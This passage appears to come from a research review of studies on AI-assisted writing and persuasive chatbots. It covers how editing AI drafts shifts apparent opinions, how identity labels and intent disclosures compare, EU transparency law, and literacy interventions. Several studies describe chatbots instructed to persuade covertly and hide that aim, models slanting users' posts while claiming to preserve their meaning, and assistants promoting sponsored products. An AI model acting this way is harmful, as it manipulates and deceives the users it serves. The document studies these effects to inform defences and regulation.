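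People left the AI's paragraph untouched 77% of the time, even though they had already worked out what they thought and had their own version to compare with it. Most edits were minor. The median similarity between the paragraphs before and after editing was 0.96, where 1 means identical, or roughly a handful of changed words in a 120-word paragraph. The researchers had planned to analyse how much people edited, but edits were so much rarer and smaller than they expected that they instead analysed whether people edited at all.

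A low rate of editing is not a failure if the paragraphs were already accurate. To check, the researchers had 10,017 other people rate the writers' own paragraphs and the AI versions, including any edits, without knowing which was which. They left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph. In the rest, the AI versions still gave a different impression of the writer:

| How the writer came across | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
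|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 |
| More optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clearer | +9.5 |
| More confident | +7.8 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Angrier | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. When asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their writing clearer, the writers gave an average rating of 81 out of 100. They gave an average of 35 for AI making their political views seem more extreme, even though they had just approved paragraphs that did this.

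### Which version is the accurate one?

People's own paragraphs may not show what they really think, although Röttger and colleagues assume they do by calling these differences distortions. Someone who feels strongly but writes poorly may come across as lukewarm, and an AI that knows their rating could correct that. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

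The pattern of the distortions partly supports this defence. AI raised apparent confidence by 18 points for writers who had seemed unconfident, but by less than 3 for those who had already seemed confident. Some of that gap is a statistical artefact, since a paragraph that happened to get unusually low ratings would tend to score higher the next time anyway. The rest could mean that the AI improved weak writing, or that it made hesitant people sound more confident than they were, since a hesitant paragraph may accurately report a hesitant opinion.

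Writers may also have come to hold their view more firmly after reading a fluent, confident version of it. They would then say truthfully that the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better, because their opinion had moved towards it. Asking them to rate their agreement again afterwards would help separate these explanations. The analysis covers what readers perceived and what writers chose, but not whether the writers' own views changed.

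In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than people's own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and was not significant for the least distorted. An editor who accepts a more extreme version may therefore persuade readers of something the editor wouldn't have written and may not believe.

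### Telling the editor, or changing the draft

In the second study, the pop-up disclaimers described in the section on autocomplete didn't significantly change how often the 669 writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Some disclaimers covered changes to how people come across that writers tend to dislike, some covered changes they tend to welcome, and some covered both. The result is some evidence that the writers' choices weren't due to being unaware of these changes.

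Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. If the writers were split evenly between three disclaimers and a control group, however, each group judged about 500 paragraphs, too few to reliably detect a rise in the editing rate from 23% to anything less than about 31%. The disclaimers also described only what AI tends to do, so someone who accepts that AI often makes opinions sound more extreme still has to judge whether the paragraph on the screen is too extreme, and by how much.

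Labelling text as AI-generated doesn't seem to make even experts edit it much more. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave researchers abstracts to edit for a mock conference, with payments designed to make them care about the result. When participants didn't know the source, they edited the AI-generated abstracts less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. When they were told the source, they edited both by similar amounts, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less, while their editing of the AI ones changed little.

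In a third study, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues had the AI produce several candidate paragraphs and used a separate model to pick the one that readers would probably find closest to the writer's own stance. This reduced the extra extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced it only to 6.2, which was not a significant improvement.

But when the system chose the more faithful version, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own only 49% of the time, compared with 59% otherwise. The faithful paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident, and writers value clarity and confidence. A company that tunes its assistant to user approval would therefore tend to move away from faithful versions, even though most users say they don't want to seem more extreme.

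### Feeling that the text is one's own

People could still use their sense of ownership to notice when an AI has taken over, and they do notice heavy use. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Those who let it write much of the essay said the result was less creative and less in their own voice than people without access did. But they were about as satisfied with their essays, and submitted them anyway.

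The share of essays that took no side was also 69% higher among the heavy users than in the control group. Because participants chose how much to use the model, this could mean either that it weakened their opinions or that people with weaker opinions relied on it more.

The result seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. This may be because the models in their study received a stated position and argued for it, whereas someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness without saying what they think will often get both sides.

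A sense of ownership is a poorer guide to AI's influence on a text once people have edited it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, and write other texts alone. On a measure of style, editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the person's own writing, but they remained 1.43 standard deviations closer to AI writing than to the person's unaided writing. Yet participants rated the edited drafts about as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19).

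The participants weren't necessarily wrong, because the style measure may count features that people don't care about, and it compared texts written for different occasions. Someone can reasonably feel that a vow is theirs when it contains the right memories, even if the phrasing is slightly unlike their own. But if people feel equally strong ownership with and without an AI draft, they can't use that feeling to judge how much of the draft is left.

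People can feel more ownership of a text even when the AI contributes more of it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. Felt ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the texts written with AI help, although some of that drop could reflect the different kinds of document. Half the participants got suggestions adapted to a sample of their earlier writing. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the other half, even though the AI's share of their text was five percentage points higher.

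People may have accepted more of the adapted suggestions because these were closer to what they would have written anyway, in which case they gave up little independence. But the suggestions were adapted to people's style, and an assistant can imitate someone's style while arguing for a view they don't hold. If this imitation makes people accept more suggestions and feel more ownership of the text, a slanted assistant that uses it could be harder to resist. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary professional tasks and didn't test that.

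### Changing how people approach the job

If editors are too lenient by default, a different understanding of the tool or a different incentive might make them stricter. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested the effect of understanding on 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use one, and the other half watched a longer version that also explained how it generated suggestions. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with an assistant that put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

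People who understood the tool caught fewer mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to catch more. Their letters contained 0.67 standard deviations more errors, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the letter's length. Understanding the tool may have made them trust it more; they did rate it as easier to use.

The study is too small for a firm conclusion, and the results of the eight-person pilot had leaned in the opposite direction. The group with the longer video also included fewer native English speakers (42% compared with 67%). The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but they could have detected only a large influence. The extra five minutes of video may also have tired people. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, but with 24 people in each, the study could reliably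 detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

In the interviews, people's feeling of control seemed to depend more on what the interface let them do than on what they knew about how it worked. P2's confidence, for example, came from being able to edit the text box.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two experiments, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing product pitches. Only some participants could use a chatbot. Half of each group competed for bonuses for the most original entries, and the other half earned a bonus for meeting a quality standard.

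In the pitch experiment, chatbot users competing on originality used less of the AI's text than those rewarded for quality. Typically, 67% of the three-word sequences in their pitches came from the AI, compared with 87% in the quality group. Their pitches also differed more from one another on six of seven measures of meaning and style. The story experiment found differences in the same direction on most measures, but they weren't statistically significant. In both experiments, people who used the chatbot still tended to write more alike than people who worked alone.

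This is better evidence than the interviews that editors can do more when they have a reason to. Participants in both experiments also edited a lot. The first full drafts they got from the chatbot were much more alike than the texts they submitted. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study were mostly happy with their paragraph and got no bonus for improving it, so their low editing rate may not apply to people with more at stake.

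However, people can earn a reward for originality by taking a position they don't hold, while an honest account of a common opinion wouldn't earn it. Jo and Raghavan's tasks also didn't include a contested question on which people could change their minds. A closer test of faithful editing would pay people based on how accurately readers could guess their real opinion.

### When the person drafts and the AI edits

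Writing the draft oneself and asking the AI only to improve it reduces distortion but doesn't eliminate it. When Röttger and colleagues' models had only a rating to work from, the average distortion across their 20 scales was 10.5 points. When the models got the writer's full paragraph, the average was 6.0 points if they were asked to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if they were asked to rewrite it. So a full draft removed about half of the distortion, and the writers left the rest in the text.

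*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares AI editing with human editing. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after getting an expert's comments. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students' revisions changed the essays' meaning a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more, mostly towards supporting self-driving cars.

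This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion. A writer who skimmed only for the conclusion would have missed the change.

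Two features of the comparison make the models look worse. The models were told to fix only the grammar but were also given comments that called for changes to the content, so their instructions partly conflicted. The main measure of meaning is also affected by word choice, which the models changed a great deal. The meaning did change in the individual examples, but they don't show how often a grammar edit reverses a claim.

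Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of such changes more directly in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The average score shifted in one direction, whereas merely making the posts clearer should have made supporters' posts more supportive and opponents' posts more opposed. Gemma, one of Google's models, made posts more favourable to every topic in the main analysis except atheism.

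The researchers kept only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original post, because people probably wouldn't publish a post that contradicted their views. A writer who asks "do I agree with this?" is therefore likely to miss the remaining changes, such as lukewarm support becoming keen or opposition becoming milder.

A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts its edits. The correlation was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a positive view but edited posts against it. The platform company's instructions also matter. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes how the team traced a slant in X's feature for explaining posts to a single line instructing the Grok model to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A user who checks only their own post can't see such an instruction.

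### From edited posts to other people's opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to ask what happens if everyone on a network reads posts that an AI has edited. In a simple case, everyone starts with the same opinion x₀ and keeps giving it a weight of λ. The other 1 − λ goes to what they read. The AI keeps a share m of each post's opinion and fills in the rest with its own neutral point, ν. Opinions then settle at

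x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

Suppose people start at 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8, and it keeps 90% of each opinion. A single edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 20%, the group ends up at 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the edit, while a weight of 50% leaves the group at 0.53, with no amplification. The amplification therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which the editing experiments didn't measure.

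The researchers also ran simulations on real networks from X and Facebook, but they calculated the changes of opinion rather than observing them. The model also can't be used to answer P2's question, because people in it change their minds in response to what others post, and approving an edited version of their own post has no effect on them.

### What would test the editor's stance

None of these studies randomly assigned people to be authors or editors and then measured their attitudes. The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes, but everyone in them was officially an author. The editing studies examined the text, readers' impressions or the writer's sense of ownership. So it remains unknown whether someone who edits a slanted draft changes their mind more or less than someone who writes with slanted suggestions.

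Editing an AI draft could make it either less or more likely to shift the editor's beliefs. An editor may treat the draft as someone else's work and read it critically, and has less occasion to develop its arguments personally. But an editor also reads a complete, one-sided case before forming a view, and the participants in Röttger and colleagues' study changed little of the text they were given.

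A fair test would need four groups, with authors and editors each using either a slanted or a balanced assistant. The suggestions shown to authors and the drafts given to editors would have to contain the same arguments. Otherwise, a difference in arguments could be mistaken for an effect of the role. By the earlier calculation, detecting whether the role halves a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 12,500 people, or about 4,500 if the researchers also ask for opinions beforehand and the answers before and after correlate at 0.8.

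A more direct test of P2's belief would keep the role the same and vary only whether people can edit. Everyone would write with an autocomplete, slanted for half of them and balanced for the rest. Within each half, some people could revise accepted sentences at any time, and others could not change them. If being able to edit makes people less wary, those who can revise should accept more of the slanted suggestions. Their opinions afterwards would show whether revising offset the effect of accepting more.

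## Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

In the autocomplete experiment, warning participants that the assistant was biased had no detectable effect. An intent disclosure is much more specific, telling users what a chatbot has been instructed to make them believe and by what methods. An AI-identity label tells them only that they are dealing with an AI system. European law now requires the label for most chatbots but has no general rule requiring the disclosure, so it matters which of them reduces persuasion.

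### One chatbot, three notices

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both on 1,500 British adults. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot's instructions, which had been the most persuasive in an earlier experiment, were to lead with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

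The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

- The control group saw no notice.
- The label group read a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on the page for at least 10 seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message.
- The disclosure group read the same card with more text. It said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and said that it had instructions not to mention this. The card also quoted those instructions and listed the methods the chatbot would use. The banners repeated that it had instructions to change their opinion.

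The server that ran the chatbot never received the group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to them.

| | No notice | AI-identity label | Label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

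The disclosure roughly halved the shift. After adjustment for people's first ratings, the disclosure and label groups differed by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), a Cohen's d of 0.25. About 500 people per group were enough to detect this difference because the chatbot moved unwarned people by about half a standard deviation, far more than the slanted autocomplete of 2023 did.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on each of the 60 issues. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about eight people per group discussed each issue, and the statistical method pulls such noisy estimates towards the overall average.

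The disclosure also left half of the shift in place. People who had just read that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, and in which direction, still moved 6.3 points that way.

### How to show that a label does almost nothing

The researchers ran an equivalence test because a non-significant difference between the label and control groups wouldn't show that the label is useless. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, as too small to matter in practice.

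One half of the test checks whether the data are incompatible with the label reducing persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and the other half checks the same for an increase. The estimated effect was 0.06 points with a standard error of 1.23, so it was about three standard errors from either limit. Each half requires only 1.64 standard errors, so the estimate passes both. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7.

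The 3.7-point limit was generous. A label that prevented that much of a 12.6-point shift would remove almost 30% of it, which many regulators would consider worthwhile. But the largest reduction inside the interval is 2 points, or about a sixth of the shift, so this null result is more informative than the one for the autocomplete warning.

### Why knowing that it is an AI changes so little

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's explanation is that the label gave people no new information. Nearly everyone in the control group already knew they were talking to an AI, and 30% of them remembered a label they had never seen. People did notice the label, since 98% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards.

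This can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when they are informative. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Only 31% of the unlabelled group thought that an AI had written the message, compared with 95% of those who saw the AI label. Although the label changed what most people believed about the author, it made almost no difference to persuasion. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI-label and unlabelled groups differed by only 0.1 points.

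Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI. A label without that word could have a larger effect. But a good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so learning the author's identity gives a reader no particular reason to reject it.

This is different for pictures. In both experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses that value if AI generated it.

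*Just the Facts* (2026) supports this account for chatbots. In conversations about conspiracy theories, people's belief in the theories fell more when the AI relied on factual argument, while rapport and storytelling were not linked to larger drops. These findings are correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the style of argument.

Many of the earlier studies that seemed to show that labels reduce persuasion measured people's ratings rather than changes in their beliefs. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people rated AI-labelled sources as less competent, or AI-labelled arguments as less persuasive, but people can give an argument a low rating and still change their minds because of it.

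### When people think they are talking to a human

An identity label should matter most if people would otherwise take the chatbot for a person. Researchers tested this in two experiments in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. They told some participants that the chatbot was human, or implied it.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and the others that they would talk to an "expert". The conversations reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by 10 points and in other unsupported beliefs by 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. However, only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. If only about half of the expert group believed they were talking to a person,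 the difference between the groups would reflect only about half of any effect of that belief.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did more to pass a chatbot off as a person. The chatbot made occasional spelling mistakes, took time to reply and was available only during office hours. The 554 participants all believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Their confidence in it fell by 7 points when they thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

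Part of that gap may come from the exclusion of 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, since the AI group had no equivalent exclusion. If those 87 had stayed in the analysis and hadn't changed their minds at all, the gap would have shrunk from 5.9 points to less than 2.

| Study | Comparison | Extra persuasion under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | 0.1 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1) |
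| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | "Policy expert" | −1.0 points (95% interval −2.9 to 0.8) |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human | −5.9 points (95% interval −9.2 to −2.6) |

The only clear effect appears when people who were told the truth are compared with people who were told an elaborate lie. Labeling a chatbot as a chatbot could therefore remove an advantage it gains by posing as a person. The label makes little difference to someone who opened a chatbot on purpose, as most users of AI assistants did.

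### Did the disclosure make people argue back?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results mostly fit the persuasion knowledge model, in which recognising a persuasion attempt makes people resist it. Compared with the label group, people who read the disclosure were more aware that their partner was trying to persuade them (0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale). They said they had looked for flaws and thought of counterarguments more often (0.49 points), and they found the conversation more manipulative (0.62 points). Anger barely rose and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group.

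Everyone had to complete two rounds, but people in the disclosure group tended to continue for longer. They wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the control group, so they didn't resist by leaving. Outside an experiment, some people would presumably close the chat as soon as they read the card. The disclosure might then protect them more than it did here, but they would also miss anything useful the chatbot could tell them.

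The experiment can't establish a causal chain in which the disclosure raised awareness, awareness led people to counterargue, and counterarguing protected their opinions. Participants answered the questions about counterarguing after they had rated the policy for the second time, so someone who noticed that their rating had hardly changed might infer that they must have been arguing back. Asking earlier wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the disclosure but not the counterarguing, and people who argue back may differ in other ways.

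The chat logs avoid the timing problem because people wrote their messages before giving the second rating. The researchers searched the logs for phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced", and found at least one in 15.5% of the disclosure group's chats, about twice the rate in the other groups. But the additional people who objected make up only about 8% of the disclosure group. To explain a 6.8-point average difference by themselves, each would have had to move about 80 points less than they otherwise would have. Most of the difference must therefore have come from people who resisted without saying so, or from another cause.

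Another possible cause is that the disclosure turned people against the campaign. The researchers had presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people who read the disclosure found its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. Some may have rated the policy lower because they disliked how the campaign promoted it, even if the arguments had convinced them as much as they convinced others.

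The experiment measures c + d from the equation at the start, where c is the disclosure's own effect on opinion and d is its effect on the chatbot's influence. Separating the two would require two more groups that talk to a neutral chatbot, with only one of them first reading that the campaign also runs a persuasive chatbot.

### What did the disclosure protect people from?

The chatbot persuaded people mostly with accurate information, presented to support one side. The researchers' automated check rated 96% of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate. Because so few claims were false, the disclosure didn't work by helping people spot falsehoods.

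The influence was still unwanted in the sense used here, since the chatbot hid its purpose and gave only one side. The disclosure gave people a reason to discount everything the chatbot said, true or false, but didn't supply the missing arguments. It is unclear whether their opinions ended up better informed. Someone who moved 6 points instead of 13 may have sensibly allowed for what the chatbot left out, or may have ignored good evidence.

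### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

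The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that this rule is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. But the notice has to disclose only the system's "artificial, non-human nature". The experiments give little reason to expect such a notice to achieve this purpose when people already know that they are talking to an AI.

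Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for. If a campaign's chatbot counted as an agent, users would learn who was behind it, but not what it was instructed to make them believe.

This duty doesn't cover autocomplete, because the guidelines don't count it as direct interaction. So an autocomplete assistant that slipped one-sided arguments about the death penalty into people's essays wouldn't even need an identity label.

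Under a separate rule, organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission says that checking spelling and grammar isn't enough for this exemption. This restriction is sensible because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study changed the AI's text very little.

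Other laws fill some of the gap. The AI Act prohibits certain practices whether or not a system carries a label, and EU consumer law bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on the EU's rules for political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisements to be identified as political and to name their sponsor. They would keep the identity label and also disclose the chatbot's goal and instructions.

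### How far the result is likely to carry

The 60 issues were unusually easy to persuade people on. The researchers chose them from 688 because the earlier experiment had found large shifts on them, which left room for a disclosure to reduce the shift. Even the least persuadable issue was at the 66th percentile. The disclosure reduced the shift by 6.2 points on the less persuadable half of the issues and 7.6 on the other half, so the result doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. But it may not apply to subjects on which people have firm opinions.

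In everyday use, there may also be less persuasion for a disclosure to prevent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that covert persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked. People learned the chatbot's goal, side and method, and that it had been told to hide all this. The instruction to hide may have bothered them most. Orchinik and Rand isolated one element by comparing a general warning about AI persuasion with one that also named the side the chatbot would take. The disclosure was also more specific than the failed autocomplete warning and, unlike that warning, it stayed on the screen and people had to spend 10 seconds with it.

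A shopping experiment suggests that disclosing a chatbot's purpose isn't always enough to prevent it from influencing people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one. When it had instructions to promote them, 61% did. Warning people beforehand and marking the books as "Sponsored" reduced this only to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. Judging by the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as 12 or 13 points, still less than the 17 needed to halve the chatbot's effect.

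The difference may be that people had little to lose here. A sponsored novel can still be a good read, so a reader who knows about the sponsorship may have little reason to refuse it. The study also measured people's choice of book, which is closer to reliance than to belief. People were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, but the warning didn't quote its instructions.

People in the disclosure group may also have answered as they thought a warned person should. The card made the purpose of the study hard to miss, although Mummolo and Peterson found little sign of such effects in online surveys. Some people in the control group, meanwhile, may have rated the policy higher out of politeness to a helpful partner, and the disclosure may have removed that politeness instead of preventing a change of mind. A survey some weeks later that didn't mention the chatbot would have helped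 to distinguish these explanations and shown whether the gap lasted, but the experiment didn't include one.

People may also stop reading disclosures that they see every day. Even on first exposure, with the 10-second wait, only 79% of the disclosure group recalled that the notice had covered the chatbot's intent. If the notice affected only those people, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points, and its average effect would shrink as fewer people took it in. The European Commission mentions the risk that people stop noticing identity labels, which it calls "banner blindness". It considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases but expects reminders in riskier ones, such as health advice and AI companions.

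The hardest problem is that a disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. The researchers quoted the chatbot's real instructions, which they had written for the experiment. A campaign that wants to mislead people could publish a harmless-sounding version, which might leave users more trusting than no notice would. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the published instructions with the ones the chatbot receives. This wouldn't catch a slant the model picked up from its training data, because there would be no instruction to disclose. To find that, someone would have to test which views the model favours.

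## Teaching people how language models work and mislead

A literacy intervention is a short lesson or message about how AI systems work and can mislead. Unlike an intent disclosure, which depends on someone publishing a chatbot's real instructions, it doesn't need the operator's cooperation, and people could apply what they learn to any assistant they use. Researchers have tried teaching facts about the errors models make, explaining that a model may be trying to persuade, and having people practise.

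### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand tested the shortest lesson, a four-sentence warning. It told people that language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first of two preregistered studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four attitude questions and a choice of which of two housing organisations should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some saw the same general warning, and others also read which side the chatbot was instructed to argue.

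| | Study 1: general warning | Study 2: general warning | Study 2: general warning plus the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in attitude change, on a 100-point scale | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.7 to 2.9 | −0.04 to 6.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.046 |

In the second study, the result for the general warning was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the result for the more specific one was just significant, so the evidence for the two is practically the same. With a standard error of about 1.7 points, the study had only an even chance of producing a significant result if the true reduction was 3.2 points. Like the first study, it estimated a reduction, and it used a different model and different topics, so it supports the first study better than the word "marginal" suggests.

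Naming the chatbot's side made no significant difference (p = 0.86), but judging by the reported test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 3 points in either direction. Naming the side could therefore have nearly doubled the protection or removed most of it, so the study doesn't show that specific information is useless. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a much longer disclosure that quoted the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points.

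Warned participants' trust in generative AI barely changed relative to other participants' trust. This null result is more informative because the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. People apparently took the warning to be about persuasion and not as a reason to distrust AI in general. However, someone can keep the same general trust in AI and still dismiss everything a chatbot says in a political argument, including the true parts.

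### What the 48% is a percentage of

Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. The interval covers only sampling error. The percentage also depends on how far unwarned people moved, since that is the baseline.

The chatbot argued against most participants' starting views, so some of that movement may have been regression to the mean, which a warning could not reduce. Extreme answers tend to become milder when people are asked a second time.

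Suppose that unwarned people move 8 points towards the chatbot's side and warned people move 4:

| Movement due to regression to the mean | Persuasion without the warning | Persuasion with the warning | Persuasion prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8 points | 4 points | 50% |
| 2 points | 6 points | 2 points | 67% |
| 4 points | 4 points | 0 points | 100% |

The reduction is 4 points in every row, but the share of persuasion that the warning prevented rises from half to all. So if regression to the mean is the only problem, the 48% is too low. Measuring that regression would require a third group that gave both answers without talking to a persuasive chatbot.

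Other features of the calculation could make the 48% too high. The warning reduced movement by a pooled average of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.4), and unwarned people moved by a pooled average of 8.4 points. Dividing the first average by the second gives a reduction of 24%. The two percentages can differ because each average weights the studies and topics differently, and because movement among unwarned people varied so much that the interval for its average runs from 0.5 to 16.3 points. A reader who takes 48% of 8.4 points will conclude that the warning prevented about 4 points of movement, roughly twice the pooled estimate.

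Chance can also inflate a pooled percentage. In the second study, each topic had only about 27 people per group. If the unwarned people on some topic happened to move a lot, the warning will seem to have prevented a large share of the movement. Pooling tends to give such a percentage more weight because it appears more precise. The researchers found no significant differences in the warning's effect between topics, but this doesn't mean much because such small groups make differences hard to detect.

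The reduction in points is therefore safer to rely on. A general warning made people's answers about 2 points less favourable to the chatbot's side than they would have been without it. That is a real benefit for a warning that takes under a minute to read, though nobody has tested whether it lasts beyond the survey at the end of the conversation.

### Playing a model in training

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a more elaborate lesson, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text. Then they learn to answer questions by imitating examples. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers according to which one a scoring system rates higher. A score on the screen gets better or worse after each choice.

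The game also teaches players how models use emotion and personal details to persuade. Players see examples of gender stereotypes and manipulative language, and produce messages about losing weight that appeal to logic and credibility. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

Afterwards, the 274 participants each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, and one tried to get money out of them for no particular cause. The third helped them book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

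| What counted as being persuaded | After the video | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to the charity | 76% | 69% |
| Paying the chatbot that gave no cause | 32% | 26% |
| Choosing a promoted hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three combined | 59% | 48% |

Fan and colleagues report that the game lowered the odds of being persuaded (the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded) by 42% (p = 0.045). The drop in the share of people persuaded was smaller, at about a fifth, or 11 percentage points.

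Even that estimate probably slightly overstates the game's effect, because by chance more of its players got the chatbot that gave no cause, which persuaded few people in either group. Comparing people within each scenario and then averaging gives a reduction of about 9 points. The effect isn't significant in any of the three scenarios alone, and the confidence interval for the overall reduction in odds runs from 1% to 66%. The game probably helped, but a few different decisions would have made the result non-significant.

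The researchers also measured payments and a hotel choice rather than beliefs. They told participants that they would not lose real money but asked them to act as if the payments were real. A person can think a charity is excellent and still keep the money, or pick the promoted hotel because it is near the station. Testing whether the game protects opinions would require combining it with a political conversation like Orchinik and Rand's.

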